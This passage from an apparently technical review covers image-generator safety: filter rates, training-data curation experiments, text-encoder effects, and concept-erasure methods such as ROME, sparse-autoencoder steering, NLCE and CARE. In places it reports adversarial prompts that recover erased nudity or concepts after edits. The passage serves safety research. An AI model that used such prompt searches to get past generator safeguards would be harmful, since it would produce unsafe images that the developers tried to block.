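| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
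| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system relied almost entirely on blocking for sexual prompts, but usually drew something acceptable for violent ones. Some of the blocks came before the generator had drawn anything, so this doesn't prove that it would have drawn nearly all the sexual pictures.

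On the same prompts, Flare showed unsafe pictures 1.41% of the time and the older Images 2.0 did so 1.64% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9% from April, although the product is the same, because the two evaluations count differently and may not use the same prompts. Rates from different system cards are therefore not comparable. In both evaluations, an automated grader decided what counted as unsafe, so unsafe pictures that both the grader and the filters missed would not be counted as failures.

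OpenAI stresses that ordinary users rarely send such prompts, so the rate in daily use should be far lower than 1%. But people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so even one unsafe image in a million would mean 4,000 a week. In June 2026, The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relayed a BBC report that a British security startup had got sexualized and graphically violent pictures out of ChatGPT.

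Video needs more checks per request. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes a video service that runs classifiers on the prompt, frames from the finished clip and a transcript of its sound. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, and Google DeepMind says it filters and labels the training data for its Nano Banana 2 image model. Nobody outside these companies can separate the effect of this curation from that of the prompt and output filters in a finished product.

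### Stable Diffusion's releases as a natural experiment

Public models allow a rough comparison, because developers curated their training data to different degrees. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two releases from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data before releasing the model in April. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.0 on weakly curated web data and released it in August with a classifier that anyone who downloaded the model could easily disable. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone did this at scale with DALL-E 2, although researchers did get it to produce some explicit pictures.

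Curation does not fully explain that difference. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered prompts and pictures, blocked celebrity names and suspended suspicious accounts. Stable Diffusion's users had the weights and could change them as they liked. From September 2022, they could use a technique called DreamBooth to teach the model a new person's face from three to five photographs, and some users retrained it on pornography. They could have done the same to a curated model if its weights had been open.

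Comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion removes some of these differences, because both have open weights. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced exposed body parts about half as often as version 1.4, roughly what an advocate of curation would hope for from an imperfect filter. But part of the drop could come from version 2.0's different text encoder, or from the I2P prompts, which were taken from a gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures and probably suit the older version better.

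In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Pictures of hate and self-harm increased the most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. This could be because developers were filtering out nudity and little else, or because newer models follow prompts better and draw more realistically. The trend can't distinguish between these explanations, because the developers differ in data, architecture and later training all at once.

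### Training the same model on different amounts of unsafe data

Friedrich and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training the same architecture repeatedly and changing only the training images. The model, PRX, is a flow-matching transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that reads prompts through a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. Every run used the same settings and lasted 100,000 training steps.

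The 7.94 million images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures. A classifier called LlavaGuard labeled them safe or unsafe using nine categories, which include violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm but not the likenesses of real people. It marked 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The researchers then built seven training sets by removing the unsafe images, duplicating them or shrinking the whole collection.

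Each finished model generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe images, with 1,000 for each category. Friedrich and colleagues call the 9,000 adversarial, but many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share models and prompts, so they partly reflect what real users ask for. LlavaGuard classified the images.

| Images in the training set | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Unsafe pictures, safe prompts | Unsafe pictures, adversarial prompts |
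|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

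More unsafe data led to more unsafe pictures, but with quickly diminishing effect. Going from no unsafe images to 1.2% added four points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarize this with a saturating curve:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Here p is the percentage of training images that are unsafe, and q is the percentage of generated pictures that are unsafe. The fraction equals one half at p = 1.2, so a training set with 1.2% unsafe images does half as much damage as any amount could. Removing half the unsafe images from a heavily contaminated dataset therefore achieves little, and most of the gain comes from reducing the unsafe share from a few percent to zero. The curve has four adjustable parameters and was fitted to only seven points, so it describes these runs better than it predicts others.

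With safe prompts, all seven models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, which may just be classifier error. Someone who never asks for anything unsafe would not notice whether the data had been curated. The overall rates of 16.6% to 26.4% are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because nine in ten test prompts were adversarial.

Three other classifiers, used to check the result, gave different rates but ranked the models in the same order. Two of them flagged 9.2% of the images from the model trained without unsafe images, and the third flagged 19.3%, but all three gave that model a lower rate than the models trained with 1.2% and 5% unsafe images. Rates also varied by chance. When the researchers trained five copies each of the 0% and 1.2% models and generated images from several random seeds, the average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%, but individual measurements for the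 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. Curation therefore has a real effect at this level of contamination, but the effect is not much larger than the spread between runs. A model three times the size gave similar rates, 16.3% when trained without unsafe images and 19.7% with 1.2%.

Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX generators and supplied some of the computing power. The company therefore has a stake in how much people expect from curation. The team is releasing the models, pictures and labels to other researchers, who can check the results. Every run used the same family of models, which is a more serious limit.

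#### Share or number of unsafe images

A developer with a hundred times more data will also have a hundred times more unsafe images to find, so it matters whether the unsafe rate depends on their number or their share. In two rows of the table, the training data contains the same 96,000 unsafe images. The unsafe rate was 20.6% when they were mixed into 7.94 million images and 26.2% when they were mixed into one million. When the share stayed at 1.2% and the collection shrank from 7.94 million images to one million, the rate barely changed. It rose at 100,000 images, perhaps because such a small collection makes a worse model in general.

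However, every run processed about 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, so the model saw the smaller collection about 26 times and the larger one only about three times. The unsafe images in the smaller set therefore also had more chances to influence the model. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the share of unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate rose from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share instead of the training time added 1.6 percentage points. This supports the view that the share matters, though the evidence comes from one run.

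The effect of unsafe training data also depended on the kind of image. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but going from 0% to 1.2% unsafe data raised the share of pictures flagged for weapons by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, and the share of pictures flagged for it rose by 1.8 points. Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content followed the amount of unsafe data most closely, whereas hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. A model can learn every part of a humiliating scene from ordinary pictures, but they don't show it what clothing covers. Developers who can check only some of their data would do best to start with nudity and sexual content.

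#### The cost in image quality

Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality from filtering. On everyday captions, the model trained without unsafe images had an FID of 28.1 and a CLIP score of 0.261, compared with 27.9 and 0.260 for the model trained on the original data. ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like a picture, was also nearly the same (−1.23 with filtering and −1.19 without). Averages over everyday captions could still hide a loss in related subjects, such as life drawing or medical illustration. Removing 1.2% of a collection is also mild compared with dropping every picture of a person, as the developers of GLIDE did.

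### Why a model trained on safe images still draws unsafe ones

The first row of the table most weakens the case for curation. A model whose training data contained nothing that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe pictures for 18.3% of the adversarial prompts. Curation had lowered the rate by only about a third compared with the model trained on 5% unsafe data.

One explanation is that the filter missed some unsafe images, and by other standards it did. Of the 7.85 million pictures that LlavaGuard passed, at least two of the other three classifiers flagged about 80,000 as unsafe, almost as many as LlavaGuard had removed. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this 1.0% is far too little to explain the output, but their own results weaken that argument, since a share of 1.2% was enough to add four points. Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They kept only the images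 that all four classifiers rated safe, discarding another 14.7% of the collection, and retrained the model, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%.

AI-generated training images may also contain unsafe content that classifiers miss. To test this, the researchers trained the model on about 1.5 million real images from the web, filtered by LlavaGuard in the same way, and the rate rose to 23.1%. The smaller dataset can't explain the increase, because a model trained on half as many synthetic images reached only 15.3%. Training on real photographs may make a model's images more realistic, and the classifier may flag realistic images more often.

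The unsafe content might instead come from the text encoder, which had learned from data that nobody in this experiment had filtered. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with a simple form of localization. They took 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, averaged the encoder's vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, d, that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. While the model was drawing, they removed this direction from each text vector c:

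c′ = c − (c · u) u, where u = d / ‖d‖

The dot product c · u measures how far the vector points in the unsafe direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. If the encoder passed unsafe meaning to the backbone along this one direction, the unsafe rate should have fallen.

| Direction removed | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% ± 1.1 |
| Unsafe direction | 16.8% ± 1.2 |
| Random direction of the same size | 15.4% ± 1.1 |

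It did not fall, although the test used 256 prompts with 16 random starts each, enough to detect a large effect. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that a concept has one identifiable place. But it rules out only a single direction for nine very different kinds of content averaged together. Nudity might have a direction that disappears in such an average, and the test did not cover the inside of the backbone, where LoCo and OrthoEraser found parts that matter for nudity.

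Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the backbone probably assembles unsafe images from parts it learned in safe ones. Earlier evidence for this composition argument, from Stable Diffusion 2.0, lacked their control over the training data. Their conclusion still rests on ruling out other explanations, since nobody observed the model combining the parts. Some of the remaining unsafe rate may also come from badly drawn images, because classifiers may mistake half-formed bodies for injured or naked ones. After a quarter of its training, the same model had an unsafe rate of 33.5%, about twice its final rate, although it can hardly have learned more about nudity by then than by the end.

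The same prompt can produce a safe picture on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, so the remaining risk doesn't come from a fixed set of dangerous prompts. In a similar test with 16 random starts per prompt, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, about 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did. A user who tries again will therefore often get an unsafe picture that the first attempt didn't produce, so checking every finished picture remains useful even after thorough curation.

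### Adding a safer text encoder

Replacing the whole encoder had a substantial effect, although removing one direction from it had none. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe content in both text and images. Friedrich and colleagues trained the image model from scratch with SafeCLIP and with ordinary CLIP, each on both the original and the curated data.

| Text encoder | Original data (1.2% unsafe) | Curated data (0% unsafe) |
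|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Curation alone lowers the rate from 20.6% to 16.6%, SafeCLIP alone lowers it to 13.0%, and the two together lower it to 9.6%. The two measures therefore hardly overlap in the unsafe pictures they remove. If they removed the same pictures, the combined rate would be 13.0%. It would be 9.0% if each removed as many percentage points as it does alone, and 10.5% if each removed the same proportion as it does alone. The combination also had the lowest rate under the other three classifiers.

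Only part of the improvement comes from SafeCLIP's safety training. Switching from T5-Gemma to ordinary CLIP lowered the rate by about two points, perhaps because CLIP conveys less of a complicated prompt. Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP lowered it by a further 5.5 points on the original data and 5.1 on the curated data. FID and the CLIP score changed little. ImageReward fell from about −1.2 to about −1.5 with both CLIP encoders, so the safety training does not seem to have caused that drop.

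These runs did not test whether editing the backbone would lower the rate further, because they did not include an erased model. They do show the benefit of choosing a safer encoder before training starts. A developer cannot easily swap encoders later, because the backbone has been trained to use the original encoder's vectors, and some newer generators have no separate text encoder to replace.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

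Developers usually fine-tune a generator on a small set of attractive pictures after its main training and before release. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models with Alchemist, a collection that had about 3,100 images available at the time. None of the four classifiers flagged any of these images as unsafe.

The unsafe rate rose in every model. In the model trained on no unsafe images, it rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, level with the unpolished model trained on 5% unsafe data. The other models trained on about eight million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Curation still helped afterwards, but among these models the gap between those trained on the smallest and largest shares of unsafe data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

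Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic and the model more capable in general, including at unsafe subjects. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the composition argument, since a model that assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts should get better at it when it draws the parts better. If the explanation is correct, developers would need to measure safety again after every round of training, even when the new data looks harmless.

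A safer encoder did not prevent the rise. In a shorter round of fine-tuning, the curated model with T5-Gemma went from 15.8% to 24.5%, and the one with SafeCLIP went from 9.2% to 18.6%. The similar increases suggest that the backbone was the source, though the SafeCLIP model remained about six points safer. Friedrich and colleagues consider training-time measures more durable than filters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters. But they can also fine-tune the model, and in this experiment fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless pictures undid the benefit of removing 96,000 unsafe ones.

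## Does knowing where a concept sits lead to a better edit?

The part of a generator that carries a concept may not be the best place to change it, though developers who edit only that part assume it is. A layer may pass on information that an earlier layer produced, and later layers may undo an edit to that layer. A feature that reliably marks where an object appears in a picture may still be a poor tool for removing the object.

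### The warning from language models

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps in editing it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it already completed correctly, such as the country Paris is in. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time and measuring how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

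They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that rewrites one matrix in one layer so that the model gives a false answer of the editor's choice. They tried the edit at nine different layers and scored each attempt by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

Edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should work better at layers where tracing gave a strong result for that fact. The correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

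ROME succeeded so consistently that there was little variation for tracing to explain. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including fact erasure, the task closest to concept erasure. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success.

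They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. Tracing would then show where information travels but not where to intervene. They tested only two language models on short factual prompts and warn against applying the result too widely.

Image generators seem to behave differently in at least one case. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, DiffQuickFix worked in the traced layer and had no effect in the eleven later ones, whereas ROME worked almost everywhere. But tracing had picked the same layer for every attribute, so the result can't show whether tracing an individual concept helps find a better place to edit it.

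### Three questions for any localization claim

Researchers often support a localization claim by editing the located part and showing that the concept disappears. According to Hase and colleagues, this leaves three questions open:

1. Does the edit work better where the localization signal is stronger? If a method ranks 28 blocks, edits to high-ranked blocks should generally do better than edits to low-ranked ones.
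2. Is the located part necessary? The same edit might work just as well somewhere else.
3. Is it the best place? An edit can succeed at the located part and still remove less, or damage more, than an edit elsewhere.

A fixed choice of layers is hard to improve on. Layer 6 was generally a good place to edit facts in GPT-J, regardless of what tracing showed about each fact. If one group of layers in an image generator works for nearly every concept, a developer can find it once by trial and error and doesn't need to localize each new concept.

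### Fine-tuning five blocks or all of them

Zarei and colleagues ran the closest test in image generators. They erased the styles of 30 artists from PixArt-α, once by fine-tuning the five highest-ranked of its 28 blocks and once by fine-tuning every weight. In both cases, they generated a picture from a neutral prompt such as "a painting", added noise to it, and trained the model to predict that noise when the prompt named the artist instead. This teaches the model to treat the artist's name as if it meant any painting.

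After 200 updates, the two versions had removed the target styles about equally well. The five-block version preserved other artists' styles better, and its FID stayed closer to the original model's. Its training was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The paper plots erasure and preservation as curves without listing the values. The FID curves lie roughly between 31 and 35, so the gain in general picture quality was at most a few FID points.

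These results support editing fewer blocks, but they are weak evidence for editing these particular blocks. Training five blocks changes far fewer weights than training all 28, which could limit the damage wherever the five blocks are. Zarei and colleagues did not fine-tune five random blocks or the five lowest-ranked ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the blocks' location from the effect of their number. Their experiment on teaching the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, has the same problem. Fine-tuning nine located blocks worked better than fine-tuning all 28, but they did not test nine other blocks.

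They did compare locations when withholding the artist's name, and the best window of adjacent blocks performed slightly better than the top-ranked blocks. The ranking was therefore good but not optimal, even on the task most similar to the ranking itself.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to a proper control in autoregressive models, because they also tested random and lowest-scoring locations, though only when swapping in a neutral prompt. Their fine-tuning against nudity worked better when it targeted specific combinations of layer and scale than when it targeted whole layers or whole scales. This is the best evidence so far that more precise localization can improve a permanent edit to a generator.

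### Where to change weights and where to aim

An editor has to choose which weights to change and, less obviously, which layer's output those changes should alter. HiRM separates these choices by changing only the first block of the text encoder but training it to alter the last block's output.

In an ablation, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* kept the weight changes in the first block and moved the target among the first three and last three blocks. Early targets removed the concept more thoroughly but damaged much more of the other content. Targets near the end balanced removal and preservation better. Causal tracing had identified the first block and did not predict this result. The ablation did not test weight changes in other blocks, which might have worked better.

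Editing in two places can also work better than editing in either one. On one set of adversarial prompts for nudity, the recovery rate in FLUX was 41.1% after ESD, which edits the backbone, and 37.9% after HiRM. With both edits, it was 12.6%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions barely changed, from 0.307 with ESD alone to 0.306. Someone who looks only for the single best location may miss a better combination.

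### Features that detect well and steer badly

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example of a component that reveals a concept but isn't a good place to change it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined four of them: SAeUron, SAEmnesia (their own earlier work), an autoencoder for the fast generator SDXL Turbo, and G-SAE, which learns from labeled concepts and which they adapted from language models. All four could find objects in a half-finished picture. As denoising continued, the area where the chosen features were active narrowed toward the object.

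SAeUron and SAEmnesia steer a feature by multiplying its activation by a large negative number. Activations are never negative in ordinary use, so the decoder produces a vector unlike any the next layer received in training.

The researchers measured this by recording the layer's activity without steering and with steering at each method's median multiplier. They also had a vision-language model look for artifacts, such as grey blobs or ghostly outlines. It found them in only 1–2% of pictures generated without an edit.

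| Autoencoder | Values outside the normal range when steering | Pictures with artifacts after steering | Pictures with artifacts after patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

The true artifact rates after steering may be even higher. When 18 people judged a sample of 150 pictures, the majority saw artifacts in 90.7% of those from SAEmnesia, while the vision-language model had flagged 39.5%. A classifier that checks only whether a horse is present would count many of these spoiled pictures as successful erasures.

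#### Patch replacement

Cassano and colleagues propose using the features only as detectors. Their method works on the grid of vectors inside the generator, where each vector, or patch, stands for one area of the picture. At every denoising step it does the following:

1. Run each patch through the autoencoder and mark it if any of the concept's features is more active than its average.
2. Mark the patches next to it as well.
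3. Overwrite each marked patch with a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same grid.

As a formula, the new patch at position (h, w) is

x̃(h, w) = (1 − M) · x(h, w) + M · x(h′, w′)

where M is 1 for a marked patch and 0 for any other, and (h′, w′) is the random unmarked position. The generator itself produced every vector that goes into the grid, so the activity stays close to its normal range. The editor also no longer needs to search for a multiplier for each concept. If the features mark the whole grid, the method uses random noise instead.

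With SAeUron's features, marking the adjacent patches as well raised the removal rate for objects from 49.1% to 85.4%, but it also lowered the share of other objects that a classifier recognized from 95.6% to 81.1%. Information about an object evidently spreads beyond the patches where its features are most active, so even an accurate detector doesn't mark everything an edit has to change.

Combining patch replacement with G-SAE gave the best result on UnlearnCanvas. The edited model left out the erased object in 94.0% of pictures, still drew other objects in 96.1% and kept the requested style in 95.9%, for an average of 95.33%. Steering with the same autoencoder averaged 89.9%. The combination beat SalUn, a conventional fine-tuning method, by only about one point. The average also does not count artifacts, which remained in more than a fifth of the G-SAE pictures.

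People compared SAEmnesia's steered pictures with those made with patch replacement. They preferred patch replacement in 885 of the 927 judgments where they stated a preference, and rated both pictures as bad in another 231.

Pictures without artifacts can still contain the concept. In SDXL Turbo, patch replacement nearly eliminated the artifacts but only raised the removal rate from 13.9% to 14.4%. For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts from 18 to 21 with SAeUron's features, but lowered them from 47 to 27 with SAEmnesia's single best feature. Steering that feature left artifacts in 98% of pictures, compared with 39.7% for patch replacement. Some of the low nudity counts that earlier papers reported for steering may therefore reflect ruined pictures.

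The paper's title is still too sweeping as advice. OrthoEraser, which was not among the four methods, also edits feature directions, but it protects the neighbouring features, and its pictures differed little from the originals. The artifacts may come mainly from large multipliers and unprotected neighbours. If so, a gentler edit to the same features could work.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

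Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Concept Acupuncturist* that locating neurons is not enough for a precise edit, because one neuron often contributes to several concepts.

Their alternative uses sparse features to decide what an edit should achieve, then builds the result into the generator's own weights. It scores features in four cross-attention blocks by how specific they are to the concept, in the same way as SAeUron, and selects the block with the highest-scoring feature. It then suppresses that feature and any others that score at least a fifth as high. The decoder turns the altered features into a corrected output y for each recorded input x, and the editor trains the block, f, to reproduce these outputs:

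Loss = average over concept prompts of ‖f(x) − y‖² + λ · average over other prompts of ‖f(x) − y‖²

For the other prompts, y is the block's original output, so this term protects unrelated content, and λ sets its weight. After training, the editor discards the autoencoder, so pictures take no longer to generate and there is no separate component for a user to remove.

The table compares this method with ConceptPrune, which sets individual weights to zero. The figures are averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. FID measures how much the edited model's pictures for other prompts differ from the original model's.

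| Model | Concept removed, ConceptPrune | FID, ConceptPrune | Concept removed, Concept Acupuncturist | FID, Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.9% | 197 | 89.2% | 43 |
| SDXL Turbo, four steps | 45.0% | 37 | 69.1% | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.3% | 81 | 95.4% | 82 |

In SDXL, pruning did much more damage than the feature-guided edit, as expected from the argument about shared neurons. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the two methods did equal damage, although the feature-guided edit removed far more.

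Xiahou and colleagues also checked which sparse features were most active before and after each edit. An edit scores 1 if it replaces all of the top features for the concept and none of those for other prompts. On SDXL Turbo, ConceptPrune averaged 0.58 and their own method averaged 0.90. They acknowledge that this measure may favour methods built on sparse autoencoders.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared neurons, because the methods differ in more than the unit they edit. ConceptPrune deletes weights and does nothing to repair other content, while Concept Acupuncturist retrains a block with a term that protects other content. CeFlune edits whole weight matrices, which are much larger units than neurons, and still did far less damage than pruning in Stable Diffusion 3. Retraining may matter as much as choosing the right unit. Pruning had one advantage on SDXL Turbo, where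 adversarial prompts recovered nudity in 2.8% of attempts after pruning, compared with 8.6% after the feature-guided edit.

The features were not always specific. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches could not remove churches alone. On some test prompts, the nudity edit removed the entire person instead of adding clothes.

Combining edits gave some support to the idea that location matters. The method had located nudity and Van Gogh's style in different blocks, and inserting both edited blocks into one model removed each concept as well as the separate edits had. Churches and parachutes were in the same block, and erasing one after the other gave a removal rate of 64% for churches, compared with 80% for erasing churches alone. But all the combined edits increased the damage to other pictures, and the main ablations varied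 the strength of the edit and the protection term without trying a different block.

### Damage to similar concepts

Content that most resembles the target is the hardest to protect. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with dog breeds and flowers, which specialized classifiers can tell apart. They tested four separate edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, each removing one breed or flower. When earlier methods made these edits, the classifiers still recognized the other breeds or flowers in 42–82% of pictures, depending on the method and the target.

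Erasing ten breeds together caused much greater losses. Besides UCE and ESD-x, the table includes three other earlier methods. MACE fine-tunes the model to erase many concepts, AdaVD subtracts the target's direction from the values in cross-attention, and GLoCE tries to edit only the region where the target appears. NLCE is the new method.

| Method | Erased breeds still recognized | Other breeds still recognized |
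|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| ESD-x | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| AdaVD | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% |

MACE and UCE removed the ten target breeds by leaving the model almost unable to draw any breed. GLoCE preserved the other breeds, mostly because it failed to erase the targets. NLCE balanced erasure and preservation better, though the edited model still drew more than a quarter of the target breeds.

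NLCE starts by finding neighbours of the target, using a large pool of terms such as Wikipedia titles, and keeps those that are concrete, well known and visually similar. It then multiplies the key and value matrices in cross-attention by

P = (I − βP_F) + γ P_N P_F

Here P_F picks out the directions of the target's text vectors and P_N those of its neighbours. The first term removes the target, and the second restores the part of it that the neighbours share. β and γ set the strengths of these terms. While the picture forms, NLCE also finds regions that still respond to the target, weakens the target's influence there and sets the strongest remaining activity to zero.

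When NLCE has several concepts to erase, it first checks which of them the prompt mentions or resembles, and applies only the matching edits. This may explain why it preserved other breeds better after erasing ten breeds (91.9%) than after erasing one (76–79%). If so, part of its precision comes from something close to a prompt filter.

The same approach helped when two celebrities appeared in one picture. After Shi and colleagues erased Bill Clinton, a classifier still recognized the other person in 96.7% of pictures with NLCE, 95.3% with GLoCE, 58.7% with UCE and 14.7% with ESD-u.

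#### Removing only what is specific to the target

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, trace much of this damage to structure that concepts share. The direction for Bruce Lee contains both features of his own face and features the model uses to draw faces in general. AdaVD subtracts the whole direction, so it weakens other faces too.

Their method, CARE, records the value vectors of a few concepts that should survive, called anchors, and replaces the target's direction t with

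d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

The M rows of B are the anchors' vectors, and γ is a positive number. The inverse matrix shrinks any part of t that is strong among the anchors and leaves the rest comparatively large. CARE then subtracts from each value vector v its component along d:

v′ = v − (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) d

(The full method multiplies the subtraction by a gate that is close to zero when v does not resemble the target.) In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the first number stands for a generic face and the second for Bruce Lee's features, so Bruce Lee is (3, 1) and Tom Cruise is (3, 0). The anchors are other faces, all (3, 0), and γ is 0.2, which gives d ≈ (0.33, 5).

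| | Before | Subtracting along t | Subtracting along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (2.92, −0.19) |
| Tom Cruise | (3, 0) | (0.30, −0.90) | (2.99, −0.19) |

Subtracting along t nearly erases Tom Cruise's face as well, while subtracting along d removes Bruce Lee's particular features and leaves both generic faces almost intact.

Upman and colleagues found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After they erased Bruce Lee, the FID between the edited and original models' pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. For pictures of Marilyn Monroe, it was 3.29 with CARE and 6.68 with AdaVD. CARE also erased Bruce Lee more strongly, with a CLIP score of 18.42 compared with 20.67 for AdaVD.

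The method is less successful when the target and the protected concepts are hard to separate. With γ at 0.05, pictures of Tom Cruise hardly changed, but the erasure of Bruce Lee also failed, and his CLIP score stayed near the unedited model's. Choosing anchors closely related to the target also weakened the erasure. When the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 under AdaVD.

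This limit matters for unsafe content because the natural anchors for a nudity edit are clothed people, who share nearly all their visual features with naked people. Protecting them too strongly could protect nudity as well. Upman and colleagues tested only characters, styles and celebrities. Shi and colleagues tested nudity and found that some remained in difficult cases unless they accepted more damage to other content.

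NLCE and CARE improve on earlier edits mostly by choosing a better direction for the edit, without first finding the layer that carries the concept. This suggests that knowing a concept's precise location isn't enough to protect similar concepts.

### An experiment that could settle the question

In the deciding experiment, researchers would make the same kind of edit in different parts of a generator. They would first rank its blocks separately for a range of concepts, including nudity, wounds and named faces, and then edit six sets of blocks for each concept.

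| Blocks to edit | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The highest-ranked for that concept | How well a localized edit works |
| The lowest-ranked | Whether location matters at all |
| Random blocks, drawn several times | Whether editing fewer weights explains the benefit |
| One fixed set for every concept | Whether each concept needs its own search |
| The best set found by trying many edits | How much better than the ranking an editor could do |
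| All blocks | Whether a restricted edit is worthwhile |

Every edit would use the same training pictures and loss, and all the restricted edits would change the same number of weights. Before comparing damage, the researchers would adjust the strength of each edit until the concept remained in, say, 5% of pictures. Otherwise a weak edit would look precise because it had changed little. They would measure damage on closely related concepts, such as people in swimwear when the target is nudity, and have people check the pictures for artifacts. They would also need to attack every edited model with the same adversarial prompts. They could then repeat the analysis of Hase and colleagues to test whether a block's localization score helps predict an edit's success beyond knowing which block was edited.

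Such an experiment would probably take little compute, since Zarei and colleagues needed only 200 updates per edit. If the highest-ranked blocks preserved similar concepts better than both the random blocks and the fixed set, localizing each concept would be worth the effort. If the fixed set did equally well, developers could find a good set once for each model and use it for every concept. If random blocks matched the highest-ranked ones, the benefit would come from changing fewer weights, not from knowing where the concept sits.

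## Is an erased concept gone or only harder to reach?

Most erasure rates come from ordinary prompts. Researchers ask an edited model for a church a few hundred times and count the pictures that show one. A low count means that those prompts, from those random starts, now rarely produce churches. It is weak evidence about any other input. It is also the easiest result to get, because whoever edited the model has usually trained it on the same word. After UCE edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in only 4.4% of pictures when they asked for it by name. When they searched for other inputs, the rate rose as high as 71.2%.

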